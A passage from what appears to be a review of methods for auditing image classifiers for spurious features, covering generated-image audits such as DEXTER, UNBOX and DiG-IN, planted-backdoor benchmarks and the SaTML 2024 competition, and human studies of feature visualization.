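The team also asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to compare generated pictures with the highlighted regions of real photographs from Salient ImageNet. When asked what kind of similarity they saw, the workers answered "none" less often for DEXTER's pictures than for DiffExplainer's. They more often saw a shared meaning or context in DEXTER's pictures, and a shared shape, colour or texture in DiffExplainer's. DEXTER visualized five units for "dog sled", and none of the pictures showed a sled, which agrees with the worker labels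 in Salient ImageNet.

DEXTER also scored higher on automatic measures of picture quality (0.94, compared with 0.89 for DiffExplainer and 0.37 to 0.82 for three older methods). One version of the measure compares each picture with the phrase "good photo of a" followed by the category's name (DEXTER scored 0.96). This is an odd standard for an audit, because the most informative picture for the category "bee" might not show a bee.

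### UNBOX and classifiers that return only probabilities

DEXTER needs the classifier's weights to compute a gradient, but many commercial classifiers are available only through an interface that returns probabilities. For these classifiers, *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradient with written feedback.

The search starts from "a picture of a random object". In each round, a generator called FLUX draws the current prompt and the classifier returns the probability s of the target category. The program then computes two quantities:

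trend = s − (moving average of earlier values of s)

intensity = max(0, 0.01 − s)

The trend shows whether the last change helped, and the intensity shows how large the next change should be. Each corresponds to a stock phrase in a table, such as advice to keep going with small adjustments or to change the subject altogether. One instance of a language model turns the phrases into a suggestion, and a second instance follows it to rewrite the prompt in at most 20 words.

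UNBOX also keeps a record of what has worked. Whenever a prompt reaches a probability of 0.01, the program splits it into words, draws a picture for each word alone, and scores those pictures. The five highest-scoring words become the description of the category. The search ends after 1,000 rounds or when the classifier has predicted the category ten times in a row. A round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so 1,000 rounds take more than four hours.

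Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on an ordinary ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, using the same 30 categories. They measured how close UNBOX's words came to the category's name and to keywords from automatic captions of 100 training photographs. They compared it with methods including CLIPDissect and WWW, which describe neurons using both the network's weights and a set of photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50, name | ResNet-50, captions | Transformer, name | Transformer, captions |
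|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| WWW | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| DEXTER | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| UNBOX | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

These are good scores for a method that uses only probabilities. In a third test, which matched the words to validation photographs, UNBOX scored below WWW on both networks (0.56 vs. 0.66 and 0.43 vs. 0.63).

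Similarity to the class name is a poor measure of how well a method finds companion features. If the "snorkel" class depends on water, "water" is a correct description but lowers the score. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a low score may reflect a biased classifier. But a bad description would also lower the score, so the score can't show that the method works. The captions are a better comparison because they include surroundings, but they describe what the training photographs contain, and the classifier may not use all of it.

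For the ResNet-50, pictures of water, waves and sea animals triggered "snorkel", and outdoor sports scenes in general, including football, triggered "baseball player". For the transformer, scenes of typing triggered "space bar" whether or not the key was visible, and classrooms and notice boards triggered "library".

The prompt search failed for "howler monkey", where changing the prompt barely affected the probability. Photographs in this class often contain dense foliage, and the researchers think the relevant textures are too hard to describe. A search over language seems likely to miss other companion features that are hard to put into words. The paper also lists human validation among its contributions but describes no study with people.

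### Two accurate classifiers for glasses

Another way to use a generator is to change one attribute of a picture and see how the classifier's score changes. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) does this with StyleGAN, whose 9,088 style channels each tend to control one visible attribute, such as the eyebrows or the lighting.

The program DETECT generates a face and uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's "glasses" score. It changes these channels one at a time by a fixed amount and records every change that lowers the classifier's confidence by more than 40%. A vision-language model then receives the original picture, the edited picture and a map of the difference, and labels the edit by whether the glasses themselves changed. Each channel gets the majority label over several faces.

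Chen and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with SWAG, a vision transformer. The two classifiers were almost equally accurate on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy on glasses | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential channels that changed the glasses | 68 | 39 |
| Influential channels that changed something else | 36 | 56 |
| Examples of the other features | frame style, eyebrow height, clothing | face width, lighting, exposure |

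Therefore, 65% of the ResNet-50's influential channels concerned the glasses, compared with 41% of SWAG's. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG relied more on incidental features because they trained only its last layers on the faces. The two networks also differ in design and earlier training, so the comparison can't confirm that explanation.

The count depends on which features belong to the category. Frame style is a property of the glasses, so a classifier that is less confident about unusual frames has a different fault from one that responds to clothing. The channels are also not perfectly separate. If changing eyebrow height also slightly altered the frames, the program could attribute a drop to the eyebrows when the frames caused it.

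When Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet-50 with some of these pictures, its accuracy on difficult generated faces rose from 93.5% to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99.7%.

### Separating the classifier's associations from the generator's

Suppose a generator trained on web photographs includes an arm in 90 of 100 pictures for the prompt "a dumbbell". One classifier ignores arms and recognises 80% of the dumbbells whether or not an arm is present. Another relies on arms and recognises 80% of the dumbbells with an arm but only 20% of those without.

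| | Ignores arms | Relies on arms |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, with an arm | 72 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Accepted, no arm | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Share of accepted pictures with an arm | 90% | 97% |

DEXTER describes only the pictures that the classifier accepts. In a set of 50 accepted pictures, about 45 would show an arm for the first classifier and 49 for the second, so a language model would probably write much the same report about both. The difference between the classifiers is obvious in the pictures they reject.

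In the first of two checks, Carnemolla and colleagues started the search from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the category "tiger". The final prompts worked about as well as before (77% compared with 75%), so a bad starting word does little harm. But the same generator made the pictures in both cases, so this check cannot reveal the generator's associations. In one search for "patio", the chosen word changed from "house" to "courtyard" to "terrace" to "patio". Once a prompt contains the category's name, the generator determines what else appears in the scene.

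The second check was to add visual cues from each report to a prompt containing the category's name. Average success rose from 65% to 81%, with gains in 20 categories and losses in three. Most of the cues were therefore useful, but because every prompt still named the category, they may only have helped the generator draw the object properly. For "miniskirt", adding "women wearing miniskirts" raised success from 19% to 100%. A prompt that included the companion feature but not the category's name would be a stronger test.

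UNBOX comes closer to this when it scores single words. A high "snorkel" score for a picture of the word "water" is hard to attribute to the generator, if someone checks that the picture contains no snorkel. A picture of "typing" is less conclusive, because it will usually include a keyboard. The UNBOX paper also uses attribution maps to show which parts of a generated picture mattered, and for "horizontal bar" they often marked the straight edge of an unrelated object. The maps help to separate an object from a background that the generator supplied, but they require gradients, which an auditor with access only to probabilities would not have.

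Another control is to compare classifiers using the same generator. A difference between their results can't come from the generator, though it could come from chance in the search. DEXTER labeled "jeep" biased for an ordinary ResNet-50 but not for a robust one, and this difference is evidence about the networks. It labeled "baseball player" biased for all four classifiers tested. Carnemolla and colleagues attribute this to the training data, but a generator that always draws a baseball player on a field could produce the same result.

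Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, build the comparison into the objective. They optimize the generator's starting noise and its text input to maximize

p₁(k | x) − p₂(k | x)

the difference between the probabilities that two classifiers give to category k. If both classifiers respond equally to an arm, adding one gains nothing. The same subtraction hides any companion feature that the two have in common.

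When Augustin and colleagues compared CLIP with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet, the search generated images of waffles that CLIP classified as "waffle iron" and of spoons on wooden tables that it classified as "wooden spoon". CLIP made the same mistakes on real photographs from a large web collection, so the errors do not depend on some peculiarity of generated pictures. The researchers attribute the errors to the way CLIP matches pictures to the words in a category's name.

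They also edited real photographs. For a unit that Salient ImageNet had marked spurious for "fiddler crab", raising the activation added sand to the background and lowering it removed the sand. A penalty kept the crab nearly unchanged, yet the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly. In another test, they raised the first "great white shark" component found by Neuhaus and colleagues in photographs of a fireboat and an alligator. The surface of the water changed and the prediction became "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark appeared. Neuhaus and colleagues had used a similar editing method to add companion features to photographs, with the same effect on their robust model.

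These edits best separate the generator's associations from the classifier's. The generator may associate sharks with a certain kind of water, but the classifier's response to a picture without a shark shows the classifier's own associations. Likewise, if a classifier labels a picture of only DiffExplainer's flowers "bee", it hardly matters that a generator made the picture.

DEXTER and UNBOX also tested, on real photographs, whether their words could help retrain a classifier. In Waterbirds, a collection of birds pasted onto backgrounds, most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. DEXTER's words for the land birds were "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard", and for the water birds "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor". The researchers used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and retrained the classifier to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst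 group rose from 62.6% to 90.5% with DEXTER's words and reached 88.6% with UNBOX's. The words were useful, but anyone who guessed "land" and "water" could probably have sorted the photographs just as well.

### Checking the language model's descriptions

A language model given the category's name may list whatever people usually write about that category. UNBOX reduces this risk during its search by leaving the name out of the language model's inputs and including a word in the final list only if its picture scores well. This protection weakens as the search gets closer to the category, because a model that has reached "gym" can predict what might come next.

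DEXTER's reports on face classifiers show how hard it is to tell a finding from a guess. Carnemolla and colleagues trained one classifier to distinguish people aged 20 to 29 from people aged 50 to 59 on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one, and trained a second on balanced data. The reports called the first classifier biased, at least tentatively, and the second unbiased. For the younger group, however, the report on the biased classifier mentioned skin tone and facial features before a "slight focus" on men. The researchers had planted only the imbalance between men and women. The supposed biases in skin tone and facial features might come from the classifier, from the faces that Stable Diffusion tends to draw, or from what language models tend to write when asked about bias.

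The 100 workers rated the four reports 4.0 out of 5 on average for how well they identified the presence or absence of gender bias. But the workers knew which classifier had the bias, so the ratings don't show whether an auditor who didn't know would have found it from the reports.

Chen and colleagues checked their vision-language model against people before relying on it. A total of 69 participants answered 1,069 questions like those the researchers would ask the model, and the researchers chose a small model that agreed well with the majority answers. They also ask the model a narrower question, such as whether the glasses changed between two pictures. An auditor can confirm that answer at a glance, while a summary of 50 pictures takes much longer to check.

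## Tests with companion features planted on purpose

The workers who rated DEXTER's reports knew which face classifier was biased. A harder test gives an auditor a network with a fault that only the experimenters know about. An ordinary network is unsuitable for this because nobody has a complete list of the companion features it has learned. Someone can use photographs of arms to check an auditor's claim that "dumbbell" depends on arms, but nobody can count the companion features the auditor missed.

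Experimenters avoid this problem by planting a feature. They alter the training data so that a chosen feature becomes evidence for a category, confirm that the trained network responds to it, and ask an auditor what triggers the category. Security researchers, who use the technique to study sabotage, call such a feature a trojan or a backdoor.

### Forks labelled "cicada"

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 features in a ResNet-50 that had already learned ImageNet. They altered a small share of the training photographs and then trained the network on the whole set twice more. There were four features of each type:

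- *Patches.* The researchers pasted a small picture, such as a smiley emoji, into 1 in every 3,000 photographs and changed the label to a target category. On new photographs, the patches produced the target category 92% to 98% of the time.
- *Styles.* They redrew 1 in every 3,000 photographs in the texture of something else, such as elephant skin or jelly beans. These succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.
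- *Natural objects.* They left the photographs alone and changed only the labels, on about 1 in every 1,500. Photographs with a fork became "cicada", apples "bucket", sandwiches "cellphone" and doughnuts "spoonbill". These succeeded 31% to 43% of the time.

Half of the patches and styles were each tied to photographs of one category other than the target. For example, a green star made the network label a wallet "orangutan", but the training data also included other photographs with the star and their correct labels. The network's accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

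The natural objects are the most like companion features, because forks in ordinary photographs vary in size, angle and lighting, as arms do. Casper and colleagues compare the fork to the association any ImageNet network learns between forks and food. They relabelled roughly 850 of ImageNet's 1.28 million or so training photographs for each object. A category has at most about 1,300 photographs of its own, so around 40% of the photographs labelled "cicada" showed a fork.

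An important difference from the dumbbell case is that the relabelled photographs showed forks instead of cicadas, whereas the arms appeared together with dumbbells. The network therefore learned directly that a fork alone means "cicada". With a natural companion, it has to learn the association from photographs that usually show the object too.

### Nine methods and a thousand participants

Casper and colleagues tested nine ways of generating images that might reveal the planted feature. Four were versions of feature visualization. They differed in whether they made images for the target category's score or for units in the layer before it, and in which of two ways they represented the image.

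Another four methods searched for patches that change the prediction when pasted into photographs of other things. One optimized the pixels of a patch directly. Two adjusted an image generator, one to produce a single patch and the other to produce a range of them. The fourth, SNAFUE, started with patches from a generator and searched 265,457 real images for those that produced the most similar activations in the network. It excluded any image for which the target category was already among the network's top ten predictions, which removed most pictures of that category. The ninth method, TABOR, came from security research and tries to reconstruct a small trigger.

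Each method produced 100 images per planted feature, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. They then surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 assigned to each of the nine methods and another 100 who saw the images from all of them. For each feature, participants looked at the ten images and chose which of eight options they resembled. The wrong options were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

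The best single method led participants to the right answer 49% of the time. If everyone who didn't recognise the feature guessed evenly among the eight options, about 42% recognised it. SNAFUE, the two generator methods and one version of feature visualization did best on average. TABOR and both Fourier versions of feature visualization gave no convincing sign of success. No method worked for the styles. Showing the images from all nine methods together gave the highest score, but the lead was not statistically significant.

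A forced choice can also make a method look better than it is. TABOR's images were essentially noise, and the researchers suspect that some of it happened to look more like the right option than the others. Every question concerned a category with a planted feature, so the survey measures how often people miss a fault, but not how often they would see one in a network that has none.

Casper and colleagues also tested 16 attribution methods on photographs that contained the patches, measuring how well each method's map matched the patch's location. Only one method, which covers part of the picture and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat a simple edge detector. This is a good argument for generating images, since the attribution methods struggled even when the photograph contained the feature. An auditor who has never suspected that forks matter may also have no reason to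 study the map for a photograph of one.

### Why the class score beat inner units

Visualizing the class score worked better than visualizing the units that feed it. Casper and colleagues give two likely reasons. A network usually recognises a fork through a pattern of activity across many units, so the image of any single unit may not show a fork. Images of ten different units also contain many things unrelated to the planted feature. The class score adds up the contributions of all the units, so the optimizer can raise the fork-related ones together without an auditor having to pick them out.

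How the researchers chose the units probably also mattered. They ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the network, doubled the activation of one unit at a time, and kept the ten units that raised the target score most on average. This ranks units by their average contribution to the score, much as Singla and Feizi's measure of importance does. Suppose a unit responds only to forks, which appear in 1 of 1,500 photographs, and adds 6 to the "cicada" score each time. Its average contribution is 0.004, so a unit that adds 0.01 in every photograph would rank above it. The emoji never appears in the validation photographs, so a unit that responds only to the emoji would have an average contribution of zero.

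The same problem hid the hummingbird feeder from Salient ImageNet's ranking, but it is more severe here because the average covers all 1,000 categories. Some of the searches for inner units also failed, leaving plain grey images. The result is therefore decent evidence against this way of choosing units, but weaker evidence against visualizing inner units in general. A method that looks for contributions that vary a lot, such as neural PCA, might have chosen better units.

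For class scores, the outcome also depended on how the optimizer represented the image. The Fourier version did worse than a version that adjusts the weights of a small network, called a CPPN, which computes each pixel's colour from its position. A CPPN tends to produce smooth areas with clear outlines and has difficulty producing fine noise. Both versions used the same network, class scores and software library, so the difference must come from the image representation and the settings used with it.

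This fits the weak results Fel and colleagues got from the Fourier version. A CPPN may also happen to suit bold shapes such as a green star. An auditor who tried only the Fourier version might have concluded that feature visualization cannot find planted features.

### The 2024 competition

The network also contained four features, each a natural object, that the researchers had kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which one challenge was to beat the 49% record on the 12 known features and the other was to name the four secret ones by any means.

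Yun's team set a new record on the first challenge. They improved one of the generator methods by penalizing patches that resembled the target category, so that a search for "cicada" would not return an image of a cicada. They chose the best patches by comparing the altered network's predictions with those of an unaltered one.

Five teams tried to name the secret objects.

| | "Lawn mower" | "Drum" | "Coho salmon" | "Punching bag" |
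|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted object | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Success in new photographs | 24% | 32% | 18% | 40% |
| Yun and colleagues | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot |
| Nicolson | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant |
| Moore and colleagues | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree |
| Nguyen | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves |

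Two teams guessed all four correctly, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. This is much more impressive than 49% on a multiple-choice survey, because the teams had no options to choose from. But they were specialists who could spend as long as they liked on four categories.

Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, tests words instead of generating images. It learns to convert CLIP's representations into the altered network's activations, so that any word becomes a direction in activation space. It then computes how quickly the class score rises along that direction. A language model supplied a long list of candidate words. Many of them naturally raise the score for a class such as "drum", so Nicolson ranked the words by how much more sensitive the altered network was to them than an ordinary ImageNet network was.

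Both teams with four correct answers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. This works well for a planted feature because the unaltered network has never learned it. But, as with DiG-IN, the comparison would not reveal a natural companion that both networks had learned. These results are most relevant to an auditor who has a trusted earlier version of a network and wants to know what later training added.

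Tagade and Rumbelow came closest to ordinary feature visualization. They optimized the pixels directly, with only weak priors, and rewarded differences between the images. They named three of the four objects. They also found that maximizing the class score tended to hide subtle features, including planted ones, behind stronger features the network had learned from real photographs of the category. Replacing the score with an objective based on cosine similarity helped, but they could still see the problem in their images.

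The constructed example of the dumbbell and the arm shows how this can happen. With a penalty on the squared amount of everything in the image, the optimizer includes each feature in proportion to its weight. Suppose "lawn mower" depends on ten natural features, such as wheels and a handle, with a weight of 3 each, and on spoons with a weight of 1. The squared amounts are then 9 for each natural feature and 1 for the spoon, so the spoon makes up about 1% of the total. An auditor could easily overlook it, even though the network responds to spoons. Tagade and Rumbelow think that finding such features reliably would require larger sets of images and careful tuning of the diversity term, which could make their method hard to use on many categories.

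Nguyen's guess of "boxing gloves" counted as wrong, but people use gloves with punching bags, and the network may well have learned to associate the two from ImageNet's own photographs. In an ordinary audit, the guess would have been worth checking. A test with planted features has only one right answer per category, so an auditor gets no credit for finding a real companion feature that wasn't planted.

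### Measuring whether a network's visualizations look unusual

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) trained 12 normal ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights, and collected 24 altered ones. Instead of using human participants, they measured whether an altered network's visualizations differed from those of the normal networks by more than the normal ones differed from each other.

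Their feature visualization method, called a caricature, takes a photograph x and optimizes a new image x′ so that a chosen layer responds to it as it does to the photograph:

x′ = arg max f(x′) · f(x)

where f(x) is the layer's list of activations. The result exaggerates whatever the layer represents about the photograph. Write z for the altered network's caricature and z₁ to zₙ for those of the n normal networks. The anomaly score is

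A = [average of d(z, zᵢ) over the n normal networks] ÷ [average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all pairs of normal networks]

The distance d is LPIPS, a measure that uses another network's activations and agrees well with human judgements of similarity. If the normal networks' caricatures are on average 0.40 from each other and 0.60 from the altered network's, the score is 1.5. Denain and Steinhardt averaged each network's scores over 50 ordinary test photographs and seven layers. They counted an altered network as detected if its average was higher than every normal network's.

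Ten of the 24 networks had undergone adversarial training or other changes that affect responses to nearly every photograph. Caricatures detected all ten. The remaining 14 had subtler faults, and the table shows how many each method detected. The last three methods are kinds of attribution map.

| | Backdoor (6) | Spurious cue (4) | Trained on blurred faces (1) | Trained without one category (3) |
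|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The spurious cue is the closest to a companion feature. It was the category's number, printed at the bottom right of 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the training photographs. Caricatures detected it in only one of the four networks. When Denain and Steinhardt repeated the test with a distance based on a different network, caricatures again detected the cue in only one of the four, and they detected five of the six backdoors instead of all six.

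A second experiment casts doubt on the explanation that the networks responded normally to the 50 photographs because none had a number printed on it. For each network with a subtle fault, the researchers compared 40 ordinary photographs with 40 that should bring out the fault, such as photographs with the number. They measured how often a photograph from the second group had a higher anomaly score than one from the first. Anything between 40% and 60% could be chance. For the spurious cue, caricatures exceeded 60% in only 2 of 28 combinations of network and layer.

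A possible reason is that a normal network's layers also respond to printed digits, as they do to any other visible marks. The altered network differs in how much those responses count towards a category, which a caricature of a layer does not show. An image made for the class score might show it, but the study did not include any.

Denain and Steinhardt designed both tests to be easy. Real networks differ in design and training as well as in their starting weights, which would make an altered network harder to identify. Half of the backdoors also involved 30% to 50% of the training photographs, which made them easier to detect. The researchers therefore treat a failure as strong evidence that a method is not sensitive enough, but a success as only weak evidence that it would work in practice. By that standard, the three missed cues are stronger evidence against the methods than the six detected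 backdoors are for them.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied people who had to judge a network without knowing what might be wrong with it. They did not test feature visualization. They tested attribution maps and two other kinds of explanation:

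- *Concept activation.* The auditor collects pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and measures how sensitive a class score is to the corresponding direction in activation space.
- *Training-point ranking.* The auditor chooses a test picture, and the method lists the training pictures that most affected the network's loss on it.

The researchers worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. In each collection, they tied one category to an added signal, which was a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other categories. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of the pictures switched to the tied category, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for any of the signals.

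In the user study, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants knew that the classifier might depend on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| | Normal, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, not warned | Spurious, warned |
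|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants gave the spurious classifier a 3 with every kind of explanation and a 4 with no explanation. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. Those who saw training-point rankings were just as doubtful about the normal classifier. Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation gave the spurious classifier a median rating below the middle of the scale.

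Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods work only when the signal is visible and the auditor already suspects it. An auditor can use concept activation to test for hospital tags only after thinking of them. Attribution maps and training-point rankings can reveal a tag only if the auditor chooses a picture that has one.

Attribution maps also produced false alarms. Normal networks ignored the tag on hand X-rays, but their maps had similarity scores between 0.46 and 0.61 when compared with a map that marked only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues class scores of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity.

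An auditor can visualize a class score without first choosing a picture or a concept, so the optimizer could draw a tag that nobody had thought of. This makes feature visualization a plausible answer to the problem that Adebayo and colleagues describe. But a blurred background would presumably be much harder to notice than a tag, because optimized images rarely have sharp, realistic backgrounds.

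### Information that people cannot see

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an automatic test of whether explanations could reveal an unknown signal. They compared the attribution maps of spurious and normal networks on pictures without the signal, and argued that very similar maps would give an auditor no reason for concern. For the tag on hand X-rays, three of the four attribution methods gave similarity scores between 0.35 and 0.39, which count as weak on the same scale. So the maps did differ, but whether this is useful depends on how much the maps of two normal networks would differ.

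In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) show how hard such numbers are to interpret. They constructed ideal attribution maps, which marked exactly what the network relied on, and maps of pure noise. The similarity between spurious and normal networks was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure barely distinguished a perfect method from a useless one. They also object that the measure uses different units for each kind of explanation, so it cannot show which kind works best.

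Researchers have proposed a more direct test, in which a separate classifier receives one explanation and has to decide whether it came from a spurious or a normal network. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% is chance level. For each planted signal, the researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-drawn shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30.

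The signals were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. The table gives the range over these three signals for each kind of explanation.

| | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training-point ranking | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept extraction | 71–74% | 57–72% |

With the three-dimensional shapes, accuracy was at least 98% even for attribution maps of pictures that lacked the planted signal and came from a category unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see nothing obviously wrong in these maps. They conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about spurious signals in a form people cannot perceive, and that researchers should look for ways to extract it.

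This does not contradict the user study, because a map can contain information that participants can't use. It also doesn't give an auditor a way to find an unknown feature. The classifier was trained on 140 networks labelled as spurious or normal, and the spurious ones all had the same signal that was used in the test. Someone auditing one hospital's network would not have such a collection, and even a perfectly accurate classifier would only show that the network was spurious, without identifying the tag.

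### Whether planted features are easier to find than natural ones

Casper and colleagues warn that planting a feature tends to create a strong association, so real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones. A planted feature is also likely to look out of place. A fork in an image made for "cicada" is obviously strange, but an arm attached to a dumbbell could pass for part of a normal scene. Participants in these tests look only at categories with a planted feature, while someone auditing an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 categories to examine and doesn't know which, if any, have a fault.

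However, the planted objects triggered their categories in only 18% to 43% of new photographs, compared with 82% to 100% for the patches and styles. In the small test by Neuhaus and colleagues, the robust model labelled 6 of 10 bird feeders "hummingbird". The two tests used different networks and different kinds of photographs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some natural companions are at least as strong as a planted fork. A network also learns a natural companion throughout its training, while the network in the planting test saw the relabelled forks only in two final passes, after it had learned what cicadas look like. Tagade and Rumbelow's difficulty with strong natural features is therefore partly specific to planted companions. If the companion is one of the category's strongest features, maximizing the class score should produce an image that shows it.

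Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on a ResNet-18 in which they had planted nothing. They found that pasting young children into photographs of tandem bicycles made the network predict "tricycle", and that pasting cats into photographs of envelopes made it predict "carton". They attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs. They attribute others, such as predicting "killer whale" when black and white birds are pasted in, to features that the network does not distinguish, much like the baseball and the shark's teeth in the activation atlas.

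These examples show that a method tested on planted features can also find natural ones, but they don't show how many it misses. The planted features give some idea of the miss rate. When the researchers added the four planted patches to SNAFUE's collection of real images, SNAFUE returned the right patch among its top ten for only two of the four.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a US intelligence research programme in which several teams built detectors for planted features in image, language and other networks. One of the most successful approaches, trigger inversion, works backwards from a network to the input that triggers a category, as some of the generation methods do. In nine of twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' detectors.

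The report's summary describes "natural trojans", shortcuts that a network learns from its training data without anyone planting them, such as associating cows with grass. If the detectors were responding to these, at least some methods would respond similarly to natural and planted features, and results with planted features would apply well to natural ones. But the detailed analysis calls the misclassified clean networks "candidates" and says more work is needed to determine whether they are actually vulnerable. In some rounds, they had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean networks, which could have caused the misclassifications without creating a shortcut. An image network could be tested for such a shortcut with real photographs of the suspected trigger alone, like those in Spurious ImageNet.

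## Whether visualizations predict responses to ordinary photographs

An auditor who sees an arm in the image for "dumbbell" will expect ordinary photographs of arms to raise the "dumbbell" score. Surveys with planted features test whether people can recognise a fault in a visualization, but not whether they can make this kind of prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, gives a simple measure for such predictions:

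explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The subtraction is necessary because people can often guess correctly without any explanation. The review defines "debugging utility" the same way, except it counts the errors people fix instead of their correct predictions. Debugging is closer to what an auditor does, but most human studies of feature visualization have measured prediction.

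### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first test of whether people can predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the strong one. The participant also saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine that weakly activate it. These were feature visualizations made with the method of Olah and colleagues in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others.

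The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with visualizations and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the chance level of 50%. Assuming they guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, they knew it in 64% of trials with visualizations and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

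This surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 participants, who were correct 72% of the time with visualizations and 91% with photographs. When participants saw only one reference image, they were correct 65% of the time with visualizations and 73% with photographs.

Participants who knew about image networks did no better than those who didn't. Participants were also not significantly more accurate on channels chosen because their visualizations looked interpretable than on channels chosen at random. This partly answers the concern that published visualizations are unusually readable, but this comparison doesn't show how often they include companion features.

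The photographs may have had an advantage because the pictures participants judged were also photographs with extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because explanations are meant to show how units respond to natural images.

The task has another weakness for companion features. Suppose a unit responds only to arms, and nearly all the photographs that activate it strongly show someone lifting a dumbbell. A participant who sees nine of them might conclude that the unit responds to dumbbells. If the next trial shows a tenth person lifting a dumbbell, the participant will choose the right photograph for the wrong reason. An optimized image of an arm alone would better show what activates the unit, but it wouldn't improve the participant's accuracy. To test whether people understand what activates the unit, researchers have to change something in the photograph.

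### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues claim that feature visualizations isolate what causes a unit's response. If so, someone who has seen a unit's visualizations should be able to predict how its response to a photograph changes when part of the photograph is hidden. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can do this.

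The researchers took photographs that strongly activate a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a square of 90 by 90 pixels with a uniform colour. They measured the channel's activation for every possible position of the square. They then made two copies of each photograph, one with the square where the activation was lowest and one with the square where it was highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

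Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image:

- Participants who saw nine feature visualizations were right 68% of the time.
- Three other groups saw nine photographs, a mixture of five photographs and four visualizations, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They were right 66% to 67% of the time.
- Participants who saw no reference images were right 60% of the time.

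The explanation utility of feature visualization was therefore 8 percentage points, compared with 6 or 7 for the alternatives. Only the group without reference images differed significantly from the others. Inattention probably doesn't explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the online participants.

Some rules that ignore the network did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the square covered less of the main object gave the right answer 63% of the time, as did always choosing the copy in which the square hid an area with less contrast.

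The researchers also measured agreement between participants with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. No comparison exceeded 0.40, and participants who saw visualizations agreed relatively little with one another. Two auditors could therefore look at the same visualizations and reach different conclusions about a unit.

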